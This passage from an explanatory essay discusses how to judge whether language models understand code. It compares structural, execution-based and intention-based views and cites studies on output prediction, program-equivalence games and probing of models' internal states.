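$$\langle s, \sigma \rangle \rightarrow \langle s', \sigma' \rangle.$$

On this view, knowing the tree, the data-flow edges and the types isn't enough to understand what code does, because they don't determine the result, as the four-line program in the first section showed. A model could trace every edge in `total = price + tax` without knowing that `+` adds.

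But predicting the output is not a perfect test of understanding either. With the normal rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct final values for 99 to 100% of the short programs that Thimmaiah and colleagues tested. When it had to list every rule and every intermediate state along the way, it got 25 to 32% of the programs entirely right. A single mistake in a long list counts as a failure, so the low score may reflect the length of the task more than ignorance of the rules. Anyone who judges understanding by execution still has to decide whether the right result is enough or whether the steps matter as well.

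No general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so no reader of code grasps the behaviour of all programs. Understanding therefore has to be a matter of degree, and of which questions about a program a reader can answer.

In Miceli Barone and colleagues' 2025 study, a model's success depended heavily on what it was asked to do. Besides the swap test, the study used a game in which one model changes a program and another has to find an input that makes the two versions give different results. Winning requires knowing something about how both programs behave, and the answer can be checked by running them. GPT-4o mini was right 1.65% of the time when `len` and `print` traded places, but in the game it found such an input 88.37% of the time without any special training, on programs derived from exercises it hadn't trained on.

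Probes have a role under both views, since they can look for values as well as structure. Ahmed and colleagues point to work by Jin and Rinard (2023), who used a linear probe to read abstractions of a program's current and future states from a model that writes programs. Chen and colleagues similarly probed for single-digit answers. For defenders of the execution view, such results are more relevant than a recovered syntax tree. But as with a syntax tree, they leave open whether the model uses the information, since it may print the wrong digit even when its hidden states contain the right one.

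A third, stricter view comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its author intends to communicate. By that standard, a model could predict every output of a program without capturing its meaning, if it did not also recover what the programmer was trying to achieve. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave intentions out and study only what the code computes, which a machine can check.
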